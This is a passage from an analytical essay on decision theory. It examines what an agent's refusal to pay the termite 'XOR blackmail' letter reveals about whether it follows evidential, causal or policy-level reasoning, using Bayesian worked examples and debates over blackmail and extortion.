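The explanations must not overlap, so "updating EDT" covers only owners who believe the letter and apply EDT's formula after it arrives. An EDT owner who thinks the letter is a hoax belongs under "disbelief". "Policy-level reasoning" covers FDT and UDT owners, and also an evidential owner who chose her policy in advance.

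Assume that owners who use updating EDT refuse 5% of the time and all other owners refuse 95% of the time. The 5% allows for slips, misreadings and the unusual beliefs under which EDT recommends refusing.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of refusing | Probability after a refusal | Probability after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating EDT | 30% | 5% | 2.2% | 89.1% |
| CDT | 20% | 95% | 27.9% | 3.1% |
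| Policy-level reasoning | 20% | 95% | 27.9% | 3.1% |
| Rule-based refusal | 20% | 95% | 27.9% | 3.1% |
| Disbelief of the letter | 10% | 95% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The overall chance of a refusal is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for a payment. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(policy-level reasoning | refusal) = (0.2 × 0.95) / 0.68 ≈ 0.28

P(updating EDT | payment) = (0.3 × 0.95) / 0.32 ≈ 0.89

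A refusal therefore raises the probability of policy-level reasoning from 20% to only about 28%. The whole gain comes from the drop in the probability that the agent uses updating EDT, from 30% to about 2%. Policy-level reasoning remains as likely as CDT and twice as likely as disbelief.

### Why a payment is more informative

Of the five explanations, only updating EDT makes a payment likely, and the other four make a refusal likely. A payment multiplies the odds of updating EDT against the other four combined by 19, while a refusal multiplies the odds of policy-level reasoning against the other explanations by about 1.6.

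More reliable owners would hardly change this. If every updating EDT owner paid and everyone else refused, a payment would make updating EDT certain. A refusal would raise the probability of policy-level reasoning only to 28.6%, because it would rule out updating EDT and EDT's 30% would be divided among the other theories in proportion to their existing probabilities.

The 89% figure depends heavily on the observer's starting assumptions. If the observer had given updating EDT a 5% chance at the start and kept the others in proportion, a payment would raise it only to 50%. The list also leaves out people who pay for other reasons. Suppose a third of EDT's original 30% belonged instead to owners who would pay almost anyone who asked. After a payment, the chance of updating EDT would be about 59%, and the chance of such an owner about 30%. The letter works as a test for updating EDT only when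 the observer has good grounds for excluding these other payers.

Likelihoodists would object to the percentages, because they hold that a scientist should report only likelihood ratios and leave each reader to supply the starting probabilities. On a strict version of their view, even the ratio of 19 is doubtful, because "updating EDT" does not fix a precise chance of refusing. Owners who fit that description trust the predictor to different degrees and expect different things of themselves, so the 5% is an average over a mixture that the observer had to guess.

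The ratio of 1 between CDT and policy-level reasoning is much more robust. It stays close to 1 however accurate the predictor is, as long as both kinds of owner make mistakes about equally often.

### Sending the same letter again

Repeating the test averages out random errors, which helps rule out updating EDT, but it can't separate policy-level reasoning from CDT because a refusal is equally likely under both. If slips are independent, a second refusal reduces the probability of updating EDT to about 0.1% and raises that of policy-level reasoning to 28.5%. After ten refusals, the probability of policy-level reasoning is still only 28.6%.

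Mistakes may not be independent, since an owner who misread the first letter will probably misread the second. An EDT owner who assigns zero probability to paying will refuse every time, so even a hundred refusals would not distinguish her from a CDT owner.

The observer could let the owner find out after each letter whether she had termites, but this would change the experiment. An owner who had dismissed the letters as a hoax would see that they were accurate and might start to trust the predictor. If she then began to pay, she would show that she had been using EDT and had refused only because she doubted the predictor. If she kept refusing, the observer still could not tell whether she was using CDT, policy-level reasoning or a rule against paying.

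### Belief, utility and decision rule

An act depends on what the agent believes, how much it values each outcome (its utility), and the rule it uses to turn beliefs and utilities into a choice. Changing one of these can have the same effect on the act as changing another. For example, an EDT owner refuses if she thinks the predictor is only guessing or if her dislike of giving in is strong enough, and a CDT owner pays if she thinks the money might get rid of the termites.

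Economists face this difficulty even when they take the decision rule for granted. Manski (2004) illustrates it in *Measuring Expectations* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer an even split, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness.

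Manski imagines proposers who all maximise expected utility but differ in what they want and expect. Some want only their own money. Others care equally about both payoffs, which Manski represents by multiplying the two together. For a sum of $100, his formulas give these offers:

| How the proposer expects the chance of acceptance to rise | Offer if she wants only her own money | Offer if she cares equally about both payoffs |
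|---|---|---|
| From 50% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| From 0% at $0 to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| From 0% at $0 to 100% at $100 | $50 | about $67 |

Four of the six types offer $50, including two that don't care about fairness. If these six are the only types, an offer of $25 would identify a single one. With the letter, refusing is likewise the common choice, so it reveals less about how an agent decides than paying would.

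A wrong assumption about people's beliefs can also lead an observer to the wrong conclusion about what they want. Manski reports that if young people don't consider their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they do may conclude that they don't care about the earnings. Someone who wrongly assumes that an owner trusts the predictor could similarly misread her refusal and decide that she is not an evidential reasoner.

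Observing many choices does not always solve the problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) describes a woman who is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if she suffers a loss. If money is worth the same to her with or without the loss, she must think the loss has a 10% chance. But if a dollar would be worth twice as much to her after the loss, she must think the chance is about 5%. Even a complete record of her preferences among such bets would fit both explanations.

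Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take such alternatives. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* shows that preferences which fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one assumes the expected utility framework. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines the possible reply that some of these alternatives describe the same psychology in different notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* gives another reply, that the ordinary beliefs and utilities seem to best explain the agent's preferences.

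Neither reply helps much in telling how an agent decided to refuse the blackmail letter's demand. Causal decision theory and policy-level reasoning are different theories, not two notations for one, since they recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem, and they explain the refusal equally well.

### A more general result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much anyone could learn about a person's wants from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value she places on each act in each situation, and a "planner", which turns that function into behaviour and includes all her biases. They assume the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

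Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

The natural response is to reject such contrived explanations and prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By that measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fits the behaviour. For an owner who refuses the letter, they would be:

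- She wants nothing at all and refuses automatically.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and nothing else.
- She dislikes exactly what she does, and always picks the act she likes least.

They also prove that any sensible explanation of an agent's behavior has a rival of similar complexity that reverses all the agent's values. For example, an owner might refuse to pay because she wants to keep her money and reasons well, or because she wants to lose it and always reasons backwards.

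The result is limited because simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in some contrived languages the sensible explanation would be the simplest. They conjecture that in reasonable languages it is more complex than the absurd explanations, because human biases take a great deal of detail to specify and judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

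People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree, so the result does not show that such inference is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. An observer who assumes that the owner wants to keep her money, and that she reasons sensibly about how to do so, has ruled out the absurd explanations.

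The remaining ambiguity in the letter is milder, because a different problem could resolve it. Once the observer has fixed the owner's beliefs and utilities, CDT and policy-level reasoning agree about this letter but disagree about other problems. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier work that uses behaviour from several environments to narrow down what an agent wants. That work assumes the observer already knows how the agent chooses actions based on what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann do not assume this, so more environments do not help the observer in their setting. New problems help when the observer has already settled enough of the other unknowns.

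### What an observer has to settle separately

The owner's understanding of the problem is the easiest to check. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's that separates attitude (which choice the respondent favours) from capability (whether it can work out what follows from a set-up). An observer could test the owner's capability by asking whether an owner who would pay can ever receive the standard letter while she has termites, since the answer is no under any decision theory.

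*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) gives a procedure, within its own model of choice, for inferring an agent's utilities from choices between sure outcomes, and then its beliefs from choices between bets and sure outcomes. The procedure assumes that a sure outcome has the same value whatever the state of the world, and this assumption fails in the insurance example.

A single refusal also doesn't show how the agent breaks ties. An owner who holds only the termites fixed is indifferent between paying and refusing, so her refusal might be only a tie-break.

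The observer can instead set the rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes studies in which researchers gave people tasks with known rewards and used the results to infer what those people believed or how erratically they chose.

Manski recommends measuring beliefs by asking people directly for probabilities. CDT and EDT owners who trust an infallible predictor would both put the chance of termites at 0% if they pay and 100% if they refuse, although only the EDT owners pay. An owner who thought the letter was a hoax would stay near 10% in both cases. Manski acknowledges concerns that such answers may not reflect what people really think. The question could also influence the choice by prompting an owner to treat her payment as evidence when she otherwise wouldn't.

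The observer also needs to know what options the owner thinks she has. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that a mistake about the available options can ruin an inference about what someone wants. If the owner believes, contrary to the set-up, that she can get a cheap inspection, she might refuse for that reason alone.

If the agent is a computer program, it may be possible to inspect its reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a strong hand who calls rather than folds. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. Both explanations fit her call, but the algorithms they write out for the two cases are plainly different. They warn that reading the code can tell the explanations apart only if its labels,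 such as the one for her chance of winning, mean what they appear to mean. In practice, they add, one could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, which removes the uncertainty about her beliefs.

In the worked example, establishing beforehand that the owner understands and believes the letter would raise the probability of policy-level reasoning after a refusal to about 32%. Also ruling out a general norm against paying would raise it to about 48%. CDT would then have the same probability, and more copies of the same letter would not help distinguish the two.

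## Could the agent refuse because it does not believe the letter?

An owner who thinks the letter is a hoax has no reason to treat paying as evidence that her house is sound, so she may refuse to pay even if she follows EDT. Whether doubt can explain her refusal depends on how strong the doubt is and how large the possible damage is compared with the demand.

Each version of the problem gives the sender a reputation for honesty to try to rule out such doubts, and in *Termite dilemma* he is "known to be absolutely honest". But the owner could still doubt that he follows the stated rule, since he may not deserve his reputation, or that he can tell what she will do, since an honest sender may be bad at predicting.

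### Doubting that the sender follows the rule

Suppose that before any letter comes, the owner assigns probability h to the sender being an honest and infallible predictor, and 1 − h to his being a fraud who mails the same letter to everybody. Suppose also that, before she takes the letter into account, her choice is no evidence about the sender or the termites.

If she would pay, the fraud writes to her whether or not she has termites, while the honest predictor writes only if her house is sound. Bayes' theorem then gives:

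P(termites | letter, pay) = 0.1(1 − h) / (0.1(1 − h) + 0.9)

If she would refuse, the honest predictor writes only if she has termites:

P(termites | letter, refuse) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − h))

When h is 1, these are 0 and 1, as they are for an owner who trusts the letter completely. When h is 0, both stay at 10%. An EDT owner pays if the difference between them, times the damage, is more than the demand. The table gives the results for the standard letter.

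| Chance that the sender is honest (h) | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Gap multiplied by $1,000,000 | What EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 52.6% | about $515,000 | Pay |
| 50% | 5.3% | 18.2% | about $129,000 | Pay |
| 10% | 9.1% | 11.0% | about $19,000 | Pay |
| 1% | 9.91% | 10.09% | about $1,800 | Pay |
| 0.1% | 9.99% | 10.01% | about $180 | Refuse |

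The recommendation changes when h is about 0.55%, so an EDT owner who is 99% sure the letter is a fraud still pays. To refuse, she would have to think there were at least 180 frauds for every honest predictor.

The owner's choice also affects how honest the sender looks. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that he is honest (h). If she supposes she will refuse, that chance drops to about 9%, because an honest predictor rarely writes to people who refuse. This is why her chance of termites rises only to 18%. If she supposes she will pay, the chance that he is honest stays at about 47%.

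The threshold depends on what the owner thinks a dishonest sender would do. Among frauds who choose recipients blindly, one who mails everybody gives her the most reason for doubt, because he is certain to write to her. If the fraud wrote to only one owner in a hundred, an EDT owner would refuse only if h were below about 0.006%. If the sender is a systematic liar, who writes only when the letter's claim is false, paying after receiving a letter is instead a sign of termites. An owner who thinks the sender is as likely to be a liar as an honest predictor has no reason to pay, however likely she thinks each is.

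A real recipient of such a letter could reasonably set h far below 0.55%, because people have met many frauds and no infallible predictors. If EDT owners were known to pay on a 1% chance of honesty, frauds would have more reason to write to them, and an owner who knew this would lower h further. The standard letter therefore rules out disbelief as an EDT owner's reason for refusing only if the owner gives the set-up at least a small chance of being true. An experimenter can test more doubtful owners by reducing the demand. If the sender asks for $1 instead of $1,000, an EDT owner will pay even if she thinks there is only a 1 in 100,000 chance that he is honest.

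### Doubting that the sender can predict

Suppose the owner is sure the sender is honest but thinks he predicts her choice correctly only with probability r, which is the same whether she would pay or refuse. An EDT owner who receives the standard letter pays once r exceeds about 50.14%.

That figure and the 0.55% for honesty come from the same calculation. Let k be the number of times more likely the letter is to arrive when its claim is true than when it is false. For an honest predictor who makes mistakes, k is r / (1 − r). For a sender who may be a fraud but is otherwise infallible, k is 1 / (1 − h). With a 10% prior chance of termites, either doubt gives:

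P(termites | letter, pay) = 1 / (1 + 9k)

P(termites | letter, refuse) = k / (k + 9)

At k = 1, both probabilities are 10%. When k is about 1.0056, they differ by 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to justify paying $1,000 to avoid $1,000,000 of damage. An owner who thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender is a fraud should therefore act the same way as one who trusts an honest predictor to be right two times in three.

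An EDT owner can doubt both the sender's honesty and the sender's accuracy and still pay. Suppose she gives the sender only a 5% chance of being honest, and thinks that even an honest sender would be right only 60% of the time. Then k is about 1.010, and she pays.

The owner does have to believe that the sender predicts better than chance both for owners who pay and for owners who refuse. In a town where 95% of owners refuse, a sender who always predicts refusal is right 95% of the time. But he writes to every infested house and to no others, so the letter proves that the owner has termites whether or not she pays. An EDT owner therefore refuses. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) avoids this difficulty in Newcomb's problem by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both.

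### Lower stakes

A much weaker doubt can explain a refusal when the cost of the damage is closer to the amount demanded. In the table, the demand stays at $1,000 and the prior chance of termites stays at 10%. Each threshold applies to an owner who has only that one doubt.

| Termite damage | EDT pays if the chance of an honest sender is above | EDT pays if an honest sender's accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
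| $1,000,000 | 0.55% | 50.14% |
| $100,000 | 5.4% | 51.4% |
| $10,000 | 42% | 63% |
| $5,000 | 64% | 74% |

Suppose an owner who follows EDT gives the sender an even chance of being honest. Her two probabilities of termites then differ by about 13 percentage points. With $1,000,000 at stake, she would pay up to $129,000, so she pays. With $5,000 at stake, she would pay only up to about $650, so she refuses. An observer who saw only the refusal might think she follows CDT.

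The original stock-market version is even more sensitive to doubt, because the demand is two thirds of the possible loss and the prior chance of a scandal is only 0.4%. Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor for simplicity, but with these numbers their EDT agent pays only if it is more than about 99.8% sure that the researcher follows the rule, or if an honest researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. If the agent were 99% sure that the researcher follows the rule, refusing would leave a 29% chance of a scandal. The expected loss would be about $43 million, less than the $100 million demanded, so the agent would refuse.

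Low stakes cause the same difficulty in experiments with real money. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested 1,305 people, most of them on a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box A held $1, and box B held $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only B. In their second study, more than 40% of the participants who were told about an AI prediction took only B, compared with about 15% of those who were told that a random device had filled the box. Those told about an AI prediction estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average.

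The researchers found no significant difference in this belief between people who took one box and people who took both. They conclude that belief in the predictor was not enough to explain the choice, and that some participants reasoned evidentially while others reasoned causally. But with prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends taking B alone only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. A participant who believed the predictor was 62% accurate and took both boxes could have been reasoning either evidentially or causally. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the same belief would have been more than enough for EDT to recommend B alone.

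An observer can use this sensitivity by sending the same owner two letters that differ only in the damage. An EDT owner with moderate doubts about the letter refuses to pay when the damage is $5,000 but pays when it is $1,000,000. Owners who use CDT or policy-level reasoning refuse in both cases.

### Refusing without calculating

So far the owner has weighed her doubts against the damage. Many people who get a letter from a stranger asking for money don't do this, but recognise it as a scam and throw it away. Increasing the damage from $1,000,000 to $100,000,000 would not change their response, and might make the letter look more like a scam. Because they refuse at every level of damage, their refusals look the same as a CDT owner's.

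People asked about the letter in an experiment can also reject the story. They may think that nobody could predict them so well, and answer as they would if a real letter arrived. Philosophers have raised this kind of objection to Newcomb's problem. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed calling even a version with a 90% accurate predictor a "science-fictional situation" that no real person will ever face. J. L. Mackie went further in 1977 and argued that no conceivable situation fits everything the problem is meant to include.

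Neal's version requires participants to have such strong evidence for the set-up that they ignore the possibility that it is false. We can stipulate this about characters in a story, but a reader who is told to imagine having such evidence still doesn't have it.

Neal answers the sceptics by making the predictor less accurate. He argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. But ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices would be enough to make EDT and CDT disagree. The same change works for the termite letter. Suppose an honest sender predicts from a questionnaire and is right 60% of the time. The chance of termites is then about 7% if the owner pays and 14% if she refuses, and EDT recommends paying by a wide margin. Someone who refused to imagine an infallible predictor might accept this one, although someone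 who throws away all such letters would still refuse to pay.

The kind of predictor may matter as well. Naito and Shirado gave 303 people three everyday stories modelled on Newcomb's problem, including one about a job interview. People gave up the extra benefit in 10.6% of cases when nobody predicted their choice, 26.7% when an AI did and 36.6% when a human expert did. Some of their comments suggested that they found predictions from a human expert more acceptable. An agent that refuses to pay in a story with one kind of predictor may therefore pay in a story with another.

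### Asking for the probabilities first

An observer can detect disbelief, whether or not the owner calculates, by asking her for probabilities directly, as Manski recommends. Before the owner chooses, the observer asks how likely she is to have termites if she pays and if she refuses. The observer then doesn't need to work out h, r or her prior chance of termites, because EDT uses only the gap between her two answers. If she answers 8% and 12%, her expected damage is $40,000 lower if she pays when termites would do $1,000,000 of damage, and $200 lower when they would do $5,000. EDT recommends paying $1,000 in the first case and refusing in the second.

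If she answers 10% both times and refuses, it may be because she doesn't believe the letter, or because of CDT or policy-level reasoning. Answering 100% both times would mean something different, for instance that she is sure she will refuse and thinks she could pay only through a slip that the predictor would miss.

If her answers are far enough apart and she still refuses, neither disbelief nor the updating form of EDT explains the refusal. A CDT owner can give unequal answers without contradiction because, like the CDT agent Yudkowsky and Soares describe, she knows such probabilities but does not choose by them. She can agree that paying would be excellent evidence that the house is sound and still refuse to pay.

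Asking the owner how likely termites are "if you pay" is ambiguous. If a CDT owner takes this as a question about what her payment would change, she gives the same probability of termites whether she pays or not, even if she trusts the predictor. An observer would then mistake her for someone who thinks the letter is a hoax. It is better to ask her to suppose she later learns that she paid, and then to say how likely it is that she had termites on the day the letter was sent. Specifying the day also keeps any belief that paying gets rid of termites from affecting her answer.

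Naito and Shirado asked participants to imagine playing 100 times and say how often the AI would predict the choice they had made, instead of asking for a bare percentage. The answer shows how accurate a participant thinks the AI is only for the act that participant chose. A participant who took both boxes might expect the AI to be right about people who take both and have no idea how accurate it would be about people who take one. With the letter, the observer needs the agent's estimate for each act, paying and refusing.

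They asked this question after the choice but before participants learned the result, which they say makes after-the-fact justification unlikely. Participants could still adjust a stated belief to fit a choice they had already made, and the second experiment in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives some reason for concern. Participants could take or refuse $1,000, knowing that a machine with a perfect record had put $1 million in their bank account if it predicted they would refuse. Afterwards they imagined forgetting what they had done and said what they would prefer to learn. Of the 61 who took the $1,000, 56 hoped to learn that they had taken it, although this would almost certainly mean they had missed the million. They may have doubted the machine or wanted their two answers to agree.

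Asking before the choice is also risky, because the question can change how people decide. The same paper reports that 84.8% of participants in its first experiment refused the $1,000, compared with 33.7% in its second. The first experiment checked understanding with two questions, both about cases where the machine was right, while the second used four, including some about cases where it was wrong. The researchers think this was probably the main reason for the difference, and suggest that the first set drew attention to the link between choice and prediction, while the second reminded people that the money was already there or not. But the second experiment also explained how the machine gathered its information and recruited people through a different website, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. In each experiment, about 70% of participants failed the instructions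 or checks and were left out.

Questions about termites "if you pay" and "if you refuse" resemble the first set. They draw attention to the connection EDT relies on, so an owner who would have thrown the letter away might start to treat her payment as good news. An observer could measure this effect by asking a random half of respondents for the probabilities before they choose and the other half afterwards. If more people pay in the first group, the questions have changed how some of them decide. Refusals in that group would still be informative, because an owner who says that payment would be good evidence of a sound house, and then refuses, does so despite being prompted to reason evidentially.

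## Could the agent refuse because it never pays extortion?

An owner may believe the letter and still refuse because she never pays people who send such demands. In this rule-based refusal, she applies a general norm without calculating whether to pay in this particular case. She would also keep her $1,000 under CDT or policy-level reasoning, so an observer needs to see how she responds to other kinds of demand to tell the three apart.

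### Is the letter extortion?

Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the letter isn't blackmail in the usual sense. In his version of the letter, the sender adds that he didn't put the termites there.

A commenter on the forum post *Blackmail, continued* quotes a definition of blackmail as an unjustified threat to cause someone a loss unless they meet a demand. The letter mentions a payment and a loss, but the sender will not cause the loss if the owner refuses to pay. The letter still resembles blackmail in that the sender profits from the owner's fear and writes to owners of sound houses only if he expects them to pay.

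A norm against extortion can therefore explain a refusal only if the owner takes it to cover anyone who tries to profit from her fear, since the letter makes no threat. An observer can test whether the norm explains a refusal by changing the letter so that nobody profits. Suppose an honest predictor writes only if either the house is sound and the owner will burn $1,000, or it has termites and she won't. An EDT owner who refused the standard letter only because she won't enrich an extortionist will burn the money. Owners who use CDT or policy-level reasoning refuse both letters.

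### A predictor who makes a real threat

Now suppose the owner's house is sound, and a predictor will release termites into it unless she pays him $1,000. The damage would again be $1,000,000. He always carries out his threats, but making one is risky, so he threatens an owner only if he expects her to pay.

This works like Mechanical Blackmail, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts the agent will pay.

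Once the threat arrives, a CDT owner pays because paying $1,000 prevents a $1,000,000 loss. An EDT owner pays too. If the predictor is infallible, no one who would refuse receives a threat, so EDT does not compare paying with refusing. If the predictor sometimes errs, the EDT owner compares the same two sums as the CDT owner. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, both would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

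A policy-level owner also considers the cases in which no threat comes. If her policy is to pay, the predictor threatens her and she loses $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, he doesn't threaten her and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even after she is threatened. A real threat can thus distinguish policy-level reasoning from CDT, which the standard letter cannot do, but it can't distinguish policy-level reasoning from a rule against paying.

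Her refusal depends on how rarely the predictor threatens the wrong person. The table assumes that he threatens every owner who would pay.

| Chance that he threatens an owner who would refuse | Expected loss from a policy of refusing | Expected loss from a policy of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
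| 10% | $100,000 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

The 0.09% comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, whose FDT agent, Fiona, refuses at that rate. They add that she pays if the rate is 0.011%, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost her only $110 on average. A rate of 0.11% would give the result they describe.

The predictor may also overlook some owners who would pay. Let d be the chance that he threatens an owner who would pay, and e the chance that he threatens one who would refuse. The expected losses are:

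Policy of paying: d × $1,000

Policy of refusing: e × $1,000,000

When the threat is real, refusing is the better policy only if an owner who would pay is more than 1,000 times as likely to receive the threat as one who would refuse. An owner who refuses will occasionally lose her house's value in damage that $1,000 would have prevented. With the standard letter, an owner who chooses between policies refuses however accurate the predictor is, because refusing never adds to her losses.

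### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine having done something that would ruin them if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single $1 payment. FDT recommends not paying, because people who don't pay seldom receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane, arguing that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" because the threat has already arrived.

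He explicitly assumes that the blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, so someone who follows FDT could end up in this position. He also assumes that the victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing can't discourage later blackmailers.

Defenders of FDT reply that its followers almost never have to make this choice. According to *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, it is therefore irrelevant that a CDT agent would do better once threatened. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* argues that losing $1 almost for certain is worse than one chance in a googol (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) of losing $1,000,000. When critics object that the blackmailer has already made the threat, the same source replies that the agent's decision first takes place in the blackmailer's head, when he predicts it.

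The size of the demand matters more here than either side's wording suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, FDT recommends refusing a $1 demand only if he threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. If he wrongly threatened one in a thousand of them, FDT would recommend paying, as Schwarz does. So FDT gives the advice Schwarz finds insane only where hardly anyone is ruined by following it. That doesn't answer his question about the rare person who is.

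Schwarz accepts that FDT agents may receive fewer threats, and that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a more adequate test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. Among people who have already received a threat, those who follow CDT do far better. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* makes a related distinction. Almost everyone accepts that the better record of people who refuse is a reason to become such a person in advance, but it is less clearly a reason to refuse once the threat has come.

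He also finds a technical oddity. An FDT agent evaluates refusing by imagining a world in which no threat arrives, and in that world she never refuses anything. She is therefore working out what would happen if FDT's output for a threat were "refuse", rather than what would happen if she refused in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky and Soares embrace this consequence, as they do when Fiona imagines a world without the letter she is holding.

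Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts, and *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse. This dispute does not arise with the standard letter, because a follower of CDT also refuses to pay.

### A threatener who ignores predictions

Suppose instead that the threatener makes the same threat to every owner, whatever he expects her to do. Both d and e are now 1. A policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000, so a policy-level owner pays, as do CDT and EDT owners. An owner with a strict rule against paying still refuses, even though the reasoning that people often give for the rule now favors paying.

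*Blackmail, continued* describes a real example, in which American prosecutors threaten defendants with a long list of charges so that they will plead guilty to a lesser one and avoid a trial. To keep the threat effective, prosecutors must sometimes try a defendant who refuses and seek a very harsh sentence. Defendants who announce in advance that they will refuse get no protection from doing so, and prosecutors may even choose them to make an example of. The post concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in.

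If every defendant followed UDT, they would all refuse and the threats would stop. The difficulty arises when UDT agents are a minority. One commenter imagines ten of them among a thousand CDT agents and argues that the ten remain vulnerable. Others suggest that the ten could identify themselves. But the prosecutor would then have to convince the CDT agents that he can tell the two groups apart, or they might refuse too in the hope of being let off.

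Another commenter compares a prosecutor to a short computer program that threatens everybody, then gives moderate punishment to those who plead guilty and severe punishment to the rest. What defendants say about themselves doesn't change what the program does. A reply points out that prosecutors follow this routine because it works, so the justice system still responds somewhat to incentives.

A policy-level owner might refuse a threatener who writes to everybody if she thinks he does so only because most people pay. She might expect other people who reason as she does to refuse too, and their combined refusals to make him stop. To rule out this reason for refusing, the observer has to specify that nothing any owner would do affects the threatener's behaviour. For instance, the threatener might have started a machine he can no longer control, which sends the threats and releases the termites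 wherever no payment arrives. The threat should also be private and never repeated, as in Schwarz's example, so that refusing cannot build a reputation.

An owner could still refuse here because she doubts the threat. If she follows CDT or EDT, she refuses if she thinks the chance that the threatener will carry it out is below 0.1%. As with the letter, the observer should ask for her probabilities before drawing a conclusion about her decision rule.

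### Disliking to give in

A norm against paying can also enter an agent's utilities. Suppose an EDT owner dislikes giving in as much as she would dislike losing a further sum, k. For the standard letter, her expected losses are:

Pay: $1,000 + k

Refuse: $1,000,000

She refuses if k is more than $999,000. She trusts the predictor and regards paying as perfect evidence that her house is sound, but she would rather have termites than give in. A much smaller dislike of giving in is enough when the letter is weaker evidence. If the predictor is right only 60% of the time, she refuses if k is more than about $73,000.

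Schwarz uses this kind of utility to explain how a CDT agent could resist real blackmail. In his example, Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's indiscretion, although doing so would expose her as a blackmailer. If Donald is so proud that he would rather see them both exposed than pay her, he should refuse under CDT. A blackmailer who knows this has no reason to approach him. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would keep CDT and give the agent concerns of this sort.

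*A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this changes the problem instead of solving it. Deep Blue, the chess computer, did not beat Garry Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. The objection is fair when comparing decision theories, because the author of a problem decides what the agent wants. But someone watching a real person refuse can't stipulate what that person wants. A comment on Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* notes that real people care about integrity, reputation and punishing those who make unfair offers, as well as money.

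Raising the damage shows whether an EDT owner has a finite dislike of giving in or an absolute rule against paying. If giving in is as bad for her as losing $2,000,000, she refuses the standard letter but pays when termites would cost $10,000,000. If she has an absolute rule, she refuses in both cases. This test does not work on CDT or policy-level owners, who would refuse the letter at any level of damage even if they did not mind giving in. The threatener who ignores predictions is more useful here, because owners who follow any of the four theories would pay him if they did not mind giving in. Owners with a finite dislike would also pay him once the damage was large enough.

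Lowering the demand is less informative. A person who minds only the money is more willing to pay $1 than $1,000, while a person who minds giving in may find paying either amount almost equally bad.

The test can't distinguish an absolute rule against paying extortion from a dislike of paying that outweighs the largest damage the observer tries. The observer can raise the damage, but very large sums are hard to believe.

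### Is the norm itself a policy?

A defender of policy-level reasoning might argue that the rule-follower supports their view. People have good reason to adopt a norm against paying, because the norm affects who threatens them. *Blackmail, continued* recommends always resisting as a good rule of thumb, and being open about it, because blackmailers will then seldom bother. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise notes that giving in makes further threats more likely, and that a threatener who foresees a refusal would not make the threat. Such effects could explain why paying feels wrong even to people who have never heard of decision theory.

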